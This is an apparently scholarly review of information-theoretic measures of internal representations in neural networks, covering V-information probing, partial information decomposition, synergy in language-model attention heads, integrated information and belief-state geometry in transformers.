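The hardest case for R involves an internal state that is independent of the environment. Let E be a fair bit and M a private coin flip, and let the sensor show S = E XOR M, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Neither M nor S alone carries any information about E, but together they determine it. For example, if S is 1 and M is 0, then E must be 1. So H(E|S) = 1, H(E|M,S) = 0 and R = 1 bit, the same score as an agent that remembers the direction of a block.

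Marstaller and colleagues also write R as

R = I(E;M) − I(E;M;S),

and describe it as the information that M shares with E minus the part that the sensors share too. With the coin, the first term is 0 and the second is −1, so the subtraction adds a bit. James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Modes of Information Flow*, trace a similar mistake in research on time series to the belief that conditioning can only remove dependence.

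The coin is an extreme case of an effect seen in real experiments. Hintze and colleagues reported in 2018 that the three-way term is "for the most part *negative*". Whenever it is negative, R is larger than I(E;M), the total information that the internal states alone carry about the environment.

A defender of R can reply that the extra information is real. For example, an agent might choose at random whether to look left or right for a block, and remember its choice. Its sensor lights up if the block is on that side. The agent can work out where the block is only by combining the sensor reading with its memory of where it looked. Bohm and colleagues compare such arrangements to a one-time pad, a cipher in which neither the encrypted message nor the key reveals anything alone. They found that evolution often produces these arrangements. In a task that required Markov brains to repeat bits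 after a delay, some brains stored a bit across two nodes, neither of which carried any information about it alone.

On this view, the internal states add 1 bit to what the agent could know. But it is misleading to say that M represents E, because the agent would know nothing about the block if it closed its eyes.

James and colleagues use a quantity that handles the coin differently. *Intrinsic mutual information* comes from cryptography, where it limits how much secret information two parties can share when an eavesdropper has data of her own. Applied to R, it would mean replacing S with any degraded version S′ of the sensor readings and taking the lowest value:

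I(E;M↓S) = min I(E;M|S′).

Replacing the readings with a constant gives I(E;M) = 0 for the coin. Leaving the readings unchanged gives 0 for a feedforward network or a simple camera. The agent that remembers the direction while its sensors are blank still has its full bit of information, because degrading a blank reading changes nothing.

Taking the smaller of I(E;M) and R would not be enough. James and colleagues give an example in which two variables share 1.5 bits, and 0.5 bits given a third, but have an intrinsic mutual information of 0, because the third variable explains their connection half the time and creates it the other half. However, this stricter measure is also zero for the agent that remembers where it is looking. A researcher has to decide whether R should measure the information that internal states carry about the world or what they add to the interpretation of the sensors.

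### From evolved to trained networks

Most work with R still uses small evolved networks. In the 2018 comparison, Hintze and colleagues calculated R for every pair of concept and node and measured how far the concepts overlapped. If a node has 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location, they add up the smaller value in each pair, which gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. Overlap was lowest in Markov brains and highest in ordinary recurrent networks, with LSTMs in between. Random sensor errors also reduced performance least in Markov brains and most in recurrent networks. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make a network fragile, but the three designs differ in many other ways, and a trend across three averages cannot separate these causes. Kirkpatrick and Hintze, in *The Evolution of Representations in Genetic Programming Trees*, looked for smearing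 in evolved programs that combine a whole computation in one final node.

The evidence is less direct for networks trained by gradient descent. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, trained three kinds of recurrent network to watch a moving block and report its size, direction and brightness after one to five blank inputs. They measured which nodes relay information from input to output instead of measuring R, but R must still have been high during the delay. A blank input carries no information about the block, so R equals the plain mutual information between the block and the internal states. The networks answered with at least 98% accuracy, which they could not have done unless those states carried nearly all the information about the three properties. In ordinary recurrent networks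 trained with a fixed delay, the information moved from node to node at each step, so a label for a node at one step could be wrong at the next, even though R for the whole state would stay almost the same throughout.

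## Usable information and the choice of reader

Mutual information and R don't measure how hard a code is to read, because they are defined for an ideal reader that can undo any code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaced the ideal reader with a limited one. Its measure, *V-information*, is the number of bits about a property that readers of a specified type can extract from a state.

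### V-information

The researcher first chooses V, the class of allowed readers. A reader takes a state T and returns a probability for each possible value of the target Y. V might contain every logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, or every network of a certain shape. It must also contain readers that return the same probabilities for every state. Setting some of a reader's weights to zero usually produces one.

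The next step is to find the best reader in V. If a reader gave the true value a probability of f[T](Y), its loss is log₂(1/f[T](Y)) bits. The lowest average loss that readers in V can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, is

H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[T](Y)).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that ignore the state. V-information is the difference:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

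If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, usable information is proportional to the share of variance explained, R² (unrelated to the measure R).

Suppose a single activation holds a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and the target is its parity (odd or even). The number determines the parity, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But as the activation grows, a logistic reader's probability for "odd" can only rise or only fall, while parity alternates from each number to the next. The best logistic reader uses the small difference in averages, which is 4 for the odd numbers and 3 for the even ones. It gives "odd" a probability of 0.33 at 0, rising to 0.67 at 7, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. Without the activation the loss would be 1 bit, so the V-information is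 only about 0.03 bits.

A deeper reader has a hidden layer of seven ReLU units, which start to respond at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6. It adds their outputs with alternating signs to produce a zigzag that is below zero at every even number and above zero at every odd one. Stretching the zigzag vertically pushes the probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as one likes, so this class of readers gets the full bit.

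Now suppose the network's next layer rewrites the number as three binary digits, so that 6 becomes 1, 1, 0. The last digit is the parity, and a logistic reader can put all its weight on it. Usable information rises from 0.03 bits to 1 bit because the layer has done part of the decoding, while mutual information is still 1 bit. The data processing inequality (no layer can add information) still holds, because it applies to readers with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

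V-information is asymmetric. A linear reader with eight outputs can extract the full bit that parity carries about the number, by ruling out half of the eight values, but a linear reader predicting parity from the number gets only 0.03 bits.

Researchers estimate V-information by training a probe and measuring its loss on new examples. For simple classes of reader, Xu and colleagues prove that the possible error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a guarantee that estimates of mutual information in large networks lack. However, training may not find the best reader in the class. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that some probes for the answer a language model was about to write did not train reliably. It treats this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the information was absent.

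### What the probe itself learned

By changing its output weights, the seven-unit reader can learn all 256 ways to sort eight numbers into two groups, including parity. Its success on parity is therefore evidence that the activation distinguishes the eight numbers, but not that the network has even partly computed parity. A logistic reader can learn only 16 of the 256, so its success would be stronger evidence that the network has.

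Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so if "cat" was assigned "verb", every occurrence of "cat" counted as a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

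A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could come from a greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

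Selectivity also has problems. Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that a lookup table with no trained weights can solve the control task for every word it has seen. They argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe, since the goal is to measure how much information the state holds. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can recognise words in the states.

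*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort of learning the labels instead of restricting the probe. In its hypothetical setup, Alice and Bob both have the internal states, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels with a fixed code that treats every label as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far after each batch, until Bob has them all. The total number of bits is smaller when the probe predicts well after few examples than when it has to memorise the labels.

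For ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, accuracy was similar on real tags (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but the message took 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. A second method, which counts the bits for the probe's weights directly, gave 85,000 and 470,000. In the word vectors themselves, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits (302,000 against 173,000).

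Description length is the better control because it doesn't require finding a probe of just the right size. It measures something slightly different from V-information, which doesn't account for how many examples a reader needs. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and reports results for both linear and multi-layer probes.

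### What the state adds to a baseline

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can score well just by recognising the word. Researchers usually deal with this by subtracting the score of a baseline, such as a vector that depends only on the word. But a layer that keeps only the part of speech of ambiguous words, like "run", would score below the baseline, even though it holds the information the baseline lacks.

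Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline B to both probes. One reads B alone and the other reads B together with the state:

I_V(T → Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T).

This is the formula for R with a limited reader and with B in place of the sensors. Limiting the reader makes it possible to distinguish a trained language model from a random one even where R does not distinguish them.

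With linear readers on ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of information that the word alone already supplied. In the twelve-layer RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors did not supply also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

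Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit. The *floor* is the score that a simple description of the input allows, the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows, and the result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One of Garg's cases is Othello-GPT, a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, in which captured discs change colour. A linear probe classified squares as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, which is lower than the 80% achieved by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring every capture. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81% and recovered 92% of the gap. The evidence for other published claims was weaker. Probes predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's states with 94% to 98% accuracy,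 but a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation reached 92% to 98%. Garg says these scores cannot settle whether the model represents those attributes, because the conversations were role-played to reveal them.

### Letting the network choose the reader

If the aim is to find out what the network could use, its architecture can determine the choice of V. Pimentel and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the *architectural bottleneck principle*, which is to build the reader like the part of the network that receives the state. In the parity example, usable information is 0.03 bits if the activation goes straight to a logistic output unit, and 1 bit if it first passes through a layer with enough ReLU units.

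They applied the principle to *attention heads*, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. A head gives each pair of words a weight, and their probe turned these weights into probabilities for grammatical links between words. A more restricted probe, which had to treat each pair of words the same in both directions, extracted only 23 bits about English syntax from BERT, compared with 28.0 for the full probe. An arbitrary restriction on the reader can therefore make it miss information that the network could use. An untrained network did not give similar results.

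However, what the probe can extract is only an upper limit on the syntactic information that BERT's attention heads use, because the probe has the structure of an attention head but learns its own weights. When Pimentel and colleagues repeated the calculation with the weights from BERT's actual heads, no head produced anything that strongly resembled a syntax tree. The heads might process syntax jointly, or BERT might not use it in this way at all.

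The principle also helps explain when linear probes are appropriate. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%. The linear probe did succeed in some training runs, where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a network must store features as fixed directions when its output layer is linear, but can also store them in other ways when it is nonlinear. However, their theorem covers only features that a linear component can read. Transformers also contain nonlinear layers, which could extract a feature like parity from a state where a linear probe finds almost nothing.

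### Structure without labels

All of these measures require a target. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do without one by asking how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

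where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure the observer can learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random.

For example, a good pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's ordinary entropy is 256 bits, because the seed determines every bit of it. To an observer who cannot search through all the seeds, the output looks like almost a million bits of noise, with next to no structure.

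Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row of 64 turns on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned rule 15 almost at once, so its data contained little structure and little randomness. They made no progress on rule 30, so all of its information counted as random. They improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training, and its data had high epiplexity. Each of the three rules takes only eight bits to specify. In a comparison of natural data, images held the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information counted as random for the models. Web text had the most epiplexity.

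Nobody can search through all programs, so the simplest estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. Voita and Titov subtract the final loss in the same way to estimate how complex a probe is. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate crude and offer a more rigorous one, which is usually 2 to 10 times slower. It gives values several times smaller, but the two estimates mostly rank datasets in the same order.

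Epiplexity describes data, or what a model absorbs from them during training, rather than a network's state at one moment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) extends the term to an agent's internal state. When researchers know the hidden structure of the environment, the paper uses the mutual information between that structure and the agent's state. Otherwise, it uses the computationally bounded version.

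### Comparing two networks

Usable information can also replace the label with another network's state. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two states Z₁ and Z₂ *functionally similar* for a task Y if neither adds anything usable to the other:

I_V(Z₁ → Y|Z₂) = I_V(Z₂ → Y|Z₁) = 0.

For *representational similarity*, the readers try to reconstruct each whole state from the other. The score is the lower of the two shares of variance they recover.

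Whether two networks count as similar depends on V. Suppose one network stores a number from 0 to 7 in a single activation and another stores it as three binary digits. A linear reader can compute the number perfectly from the digits (four times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third). From the single activation, it recovers only a third of the variance in the digits, so the similarity is 0.33. With a deeper reader, the similarity would be 1.

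Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Similarity rose in every case as they allowed more flexible maps, from rotations and reflections to rotations with scaling and then to any linear map. In the networks without convolutions, their score for rotations with scaling closely tracked CKA, a standard similarity measure (R² = 0.937). This suggests that CKA assumes a class of readers without requiring users to specify one.

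### Do the symbols come back?

A part-of-speech probe is symbolic decoding even when its result is given in bits, because it maps an internal state to one of 45 named tags. The score also depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Parity gets 0.03 bits or 1 bit depending on V, and the linear probes of Othello-GPT fall below the floor or come close to the ceiling depending on whether discs are labelled "black" or "mine". Hewitt and colleagues accept that V is a hypothesis about how a network encodes structure. Mutual information was supposed to make such a hypothesis unnecessary.

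However, mutual information with a label needs the same label, so the choice of V doesn't introduce the symbols in the target. Mutual information also assumes a reader, but one with unlimited computing power, unlike any part of a real network. Xu and colleagues consider V-information's explicit assumptions an advantage, and Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of V a "design freedom". Choosing a class of readers also assumes much less than choosing a codebook, because training finds the reader and nobody has to specify which pattern means "noun". The score would be the same if the 45 tags were arbitrary numbers.

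The target can also be another network's state or the raw input instead of a label, and epiplexity needs no separate target. But without labels, it can be harder to tell what a model has learned. The high epiplexity of rule 54, for example, does not reveal what the models learned about it, and a researcher who wants to know has to propose something to look for. The architectural bottleneck principle makes the choice of V less arbitrary, but the syntax probe still learned from trees that follow one theory of grammar.

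The objection is therefore right about the target whenever it is a human category. V-information then measures how well symbolic decoding could work for one type of reader. The objection is weaker against V itself, since every measure of information assumes a reader, and a researcher can report results for a range of readers. Pimentel and colleagues mention reporting a range as a compromise between advocates of simple and complex probes. For parity, the results would rise from 0.03 bits for a logistic reader to 1 bit for a reader with seven hidden units, which is a fair description of how hard the answer is to extract from the code.

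## Information held jointly by many units

Information can be hard to find in a network when no single unit holds any of it. Bohm and colleagues saw this in evolved brains that stored one bit across two nodes, and the private coin that inflated R worked the same way. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) distinguishes such cases from those in which several units hold the same information. Its method, *partial information decomposition*, splits the information that a group of units carries about a target into parts.

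### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose two units, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y. *Redundant* information (Red) is available from either unit alone. *Unique* information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from one unit but not the other. *Synergistic* information (Syn) is available only from the two together. The parts add up as follows:

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

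I(Y;X₁) = Red + Un₁

I(Y;X₂) = Red + Un₂

Suppose the units X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ. Given only X₁, both values of Y are still equally likely, so I(Y;X₁) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the same is true for X₂. Knowing both units determines Y, so I(Y;X₁,X₂) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. No part can be negative, so Red, Un₁ and Un₂ are all 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

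Now let Y be a fair bit that both units copy. Each unit alone carries 1 bit about Y, and so does the pair. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Un₂ + Syn = 0, and subtracting the third from the first gives Un₁ + Syn = 0, so the whole bit is redundancy.

Examining one unit at a time gives misleading results in both cases. In the XOR case, no label fits either unit and a probe on either one gets 0 bits, although the pair determines Y completely. Even a linear probe on both units gets 0 bits, because no weighted sum of the two separates the values of Y. In the case of the copies, adding the information in each unit gives 2 bits, although the pair carries only 1, and removing one unit loses no information because the other carries the same bit.

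In this decomposition, R, the information that the internal states add about the environment once the sensors are known, is the sum of their unique information and their synergy with the sensors. An agent that remembers a block's direction while its sensors are blank has 1 bit of unique information, and the private coin example has 1 bit of synergy.

Unlike mutual information, synergy depends on how one divides the state into units. If the next layer rewrites X₁ and X₂ as X₁ and X₁ XOR X₂, it carries the same information, but one unit now holds Y by itself, so the bit is unique rather than synergistic. The method therefore requires a division into parts, though it doesn't require names for internal states. Researchers usually use the division that the architecture provides.

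### The dispute over redundancy

Most cases are less clear-cut than these two. There are three equations for four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts, usually redundancy. Williams and Beer take each value of Y separately, find the smaller of the amounts that the two units provide about it, and average the results. A common shortcut, *minimum mutual information*, compares only the averages:

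Red = min{I(Y;X₁), I(Y;X₂)}.

The two rules can disagree. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, Y is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Unit X₁ reveals only whether Y is 2, and unit X₂ only whether Y is 1. Each unit carries 0.92 bits about Y, and the pair carries 1.58. Williams and Beer's rule gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit unique to each unit and a third of a bit of synergy. The shortcut gives 0.92 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.67 bits of synergy.

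Both rules also give a strange answer when two units each hold an independent fair bit and Y is the two bits together. They yield 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the units have nothing in common and one would expect 1 bit of unique information in each. This happens because each unit provides 1 bit about every value of Y, and both rules count these as the same bit.

The *identity axiom* prevents this by requiring the redundancy about such a pair to equal the mutual information between its members, which here is 0. However, *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three units, any definition of redundancy that satisfies both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms makes some parts negative in some cases. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) derives a similar conflict from weaker assumptions for three or more sources.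 It also finds a conflict among properties that each extend a standard property of information theory, so dropping the identity axiom would not remove the difficulty.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept that no definition is best for every purpose and advise researchers to choose one that suits their data. They add that many of the definitions agree in practice.

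### Following information through time

When a network runs for several steps, the target can be the network's own next state, which also has parts. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) decomposes the information that the present states of two units carry about their next states. Information that is now redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second or synergistic can take any of these four forms one step later, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, Un₁→Un₂ is information that moves from the first unit to the second, and Syn→Syn is information that the pair holds jointly at both times.

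Mediano and colleagues illustrate this with three systems, each made of two binary units that start as independent coin flips. In one system, the second unit copies the first unit's previous value, and the first becomes a new coin flip. In another, the first unit becomes the XOR of the two old values, and the second becomes a new coin flip. In the third, both new values are random, except that their XOR must equal the XOR of the old values.

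An older measure of integration is the information the pair carries about its own next state minus the information each unit carries about its own next state. This measure is 1 bit for all three systems. The decomposition distinguishes them by classifying the bit as Un₁→Un₂ in the copying system, Syn→Un₁ in the XOR system and Syn→Syn in the system that preserves the XOR.

### A synergistic core in language models

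In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, treating each attention head as a unit. They also applied it to DeepSeek V2 Lite, treating each *expert* as a unit. Experts are blocks, and the model activates only a few of them for each token.

They gave the models about 60 short prompts, from grammar corrections to requests for a poem, and recorded 100 tokens of each response. At each token they reduced a head's output, a long list of numbers, to its size (the L2 norm). For every pair of heads they calculated the persistent synergy, Syn→Syn, and the persistent redundancy, Red→Red. They averaged each measure over all the pairs that a head belonged to, ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted one rank from the other.

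Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to the human brain, where earlier work had found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in areas linked to complex thought. Networks with random weights lacked the pattern, so the transformer design alone does not explain it. In snapshots of Pythia-1B taken from the start of training, the pattern emerged gradually and then stabilised.

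They also switched heads off in order of synergy, which changed the models' next-token predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding random noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, much more than adding it to random heads. Adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

One training experiment updated only half of the attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half worked better than training a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. The runs varied little, so even a g of 5.0 need not mean a large gain in accuracy. Supervised training on worked solutions produced no significant differences.

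In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same pairwise measures on ten school maths questions and found the same general pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. Removing synergistic heads again did the most damage and removing redundant heads the least. The change across layers was more gradual when they measured only the feedforward blocks.

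### What the pairwise score can miss

The experiments are good evidence that the ranking picks out important heads, but weaker evidence that synergy makes those heads important. As Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, the size of a head's output shows how strongly the head acts on a token but not what it contributes. The score also measures information about the heads' own future activity, not about the text or the world.

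A more serious problem comes from the definition of redundancy. Zhang and colleagues used minimum mutual information, and Riedl and Rosas report that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did too. Suppose two heads are independent and each keeps its own fair bit from one step to the next. All the information is unique, and the older measure of integration gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. But Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, and several other parts become negative. As before, this happens because minimum mutual information treats two different bits as one shared bit. It does so once for the present and once for the future, each time adding 1 bit to the persistent synergy.

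A high rank may therefore identify heads that are steady over time and unlike other heads. Such heads would be hard to replace, which could explain the damage from removing them even if they held no information jointly.

The measure also covers only pairs. If Y is the parity of three independent fair bits, no two of them carry any information about Y, so a study of pairs would miss the information that all three carry together. Measuring every combination is infeasible because the number of parts grows too quickly. There are 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources, and even GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads.

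Larger groups also raise a conceptual problem because the synergies in a system can add up to more than its total entropy, as *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) points out. For example, with two independent fair bits and their XOR, any two of the three jointly determine the third. This makes 3 bits of synergy in a system with only 2 bits of entropy.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined groups larger than pairs, using a different measure. In the first layer of three models, every group of three heads tested had a negative score, which the paper interprets as redundancy. This fits the finding that early layers are redundant. But the score is a net balance of synergy and redundancy, so a negative value does not rule out some synergy. The result also does not extend to the middle layers.

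### Two networks with the same behaviour

Removing heads links a synergy score to behaviour, at least loosely. But in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two networks whose integration cannot be inferred from their behaviour. Their measure, φ, differs from the measures above and comes from integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. Roughly, φ is how much the least damaging cut of a network into parts weakens the network's control over its own past and next states.

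One network has four on/off units. At each step, every unit computes the parity of the other three, with reliabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. For this network, φ is the product of the four reliabilities times log₂(2 × 0.78), where 0.78 is the lowest reliability:

φ = 0.440 × 0.642 ≈ 0.28 bits.

The other network is a chain. Its first unit is a fair coin, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 0.697. The first unit receives no input from the others, so cutting connections into it changes nothing, and φ = 0.

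In both networks, the input is the starting value of unit 1, and the output comes two steps later, from unit 1 of the parity network and unit 3 of the chain. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 of the parity network each contain the input, mixed with two other starting values. When unit 1 then takes the parity of all three, each of those other values appears twice and cancels out, which leaves the input. The output is correct unless an odd number of the four computations along the way went wrong, so it equals the input with probability

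(1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70)/2 ≈ 0.578,

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus 1. The chain's output is correct if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578. He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability to make the two exactly equal. However often someone sets the input and reads the output at this delay, the results cannot show which network produced them.

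Recording one interior unit is enough to tell the parity network from the chain. After one step, unit 2 of the parity network tends to match the parity of units 1, 3 and 4, while unit 2 of the chain tends to match unit 1. Most of the evidence comes from starting states for which these rules predict opposite values. If the parity network is the true one and the sensor misreads 10% of the time, the expected evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials when one unit is recorded, and after about 4 when all four are.

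The two networks behave differently at other delays, such as one or three steps. But He and colleagues also prove that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feedforward network with a φ of 0 that behaves the same way at that delay. A test at one fixed delay therefore cannot establish that φ is positive.

### Integration and use

Both networks use their interior units, since flipping unit 2 just before the last step changes the odds of the output in either one. Flipping unit 3 or unit 4 at that moment also affects the parity network's output but not the chain's, which depends only on unit 2. These interventions show the difference directly, so there is no need to calculate φ.

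φ also does not measure how strongly the output depends on the interior. If all four units of the parity network have a reliability of 421/512 (about 0.82), φ is 1.13 bits. Lowering one unit's reliability by an arbitrarily small amount barely changes the network's behaviour, but it reduces φ to 0.33 bits because a different cut becomes the least damaging. φ can describe how a network is organised, but it is not evidence that the network uses the information its units hold jointly.

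Testing for synergy requires a more specific intervention than removing whole heads, because removal destroys the information each head holds alone as well as what they hold together. If two units store a bit as their XOR, flipping one unit changes the bit, while flipping both leaves it unchanged. A network that uses the joint bit should therefore respond when either unit is flipped alone, but not when both are flipped.

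## Predictive states derived from the data source

*Computational mechanics*, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, gives reasons to expect particular internal states in a network, whereas synergy scores and φ only describe how units share information. Researchers can use the theory to derive from the data source which distinctions an ideal predictor has to keep, and then look for those distinctions in a trained network.

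### Histories that predict the same future

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, assign two histories to the same *causal state* if the probability distribution over futures is the same after both. A predictor can use the causal state in place of the full history without losing accuracy, and Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other equally accurate set of states needs less memory. This memory, measured in bits, is the entropy of the causal state. For a fair coin, the distribution over futures is the same after every history, so there is one causal state and the memory is 0 bits. A sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has two equally likely causal states, so the memory is 1 bit.

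The data often come from a *hidden Markov model*, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities make up the *belief state*. Histories that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for future symbols, so an ideal predictor needs to track only the belief state.

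Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. In A it emits 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and in B the reverse. After each symbol it switches to the other state with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees a 1 applies Bayes' rule:

P(A|1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The source may then switch, so the belief for the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the second symbol is also a 1, the same calculation gives 0.78. If it is a 0, the belief falls to 0.34.

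With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1, but most points never occur. After a 1 the belief always lies between about 0.63 and 0.78, and after a 0 between about 0.22 and 0.37. The symbol before that splits each range in two, with a gap in the middle, and each earlier symbol splits the ranges again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. With three hidden states they lie inside a triangle that has one corner for each state, and with four inside a tetrahedron. Each of these shapes is called a *simplex*. Anyone who knows the source's probabilities can draw the pattern before examining the network.

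The source has only two hidden states, but each history leads to a different belief about which state the source is in. An exact belief would therefore identify the whole history, so mutual information could not distinguish a network that tracks beliefs from one that stores its input. The arrangement of the network's states can distinguish them, because histories with similar futures lead to beliefs that are close together.

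### Finding the shape in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. An ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state, plotted in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers recorded the *residual stream*, a vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to map it to these beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

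A regression on 64 numbers might produce a shape that is not there, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also reproduced it for the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found the same gradual emergence for a source whose most compact predictive states are quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities.

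Another source emits two random bits, then their XOR, over and over. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network that only had to predict the next symbol could discard it, but the third bit depends on the first. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues read beliefs from the transformer and found that the distances between them closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This worked only when they read all the layers together.

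These results show that a linear reader can extract beliefs from the network, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without a linear format, so such a format is not inevitable.

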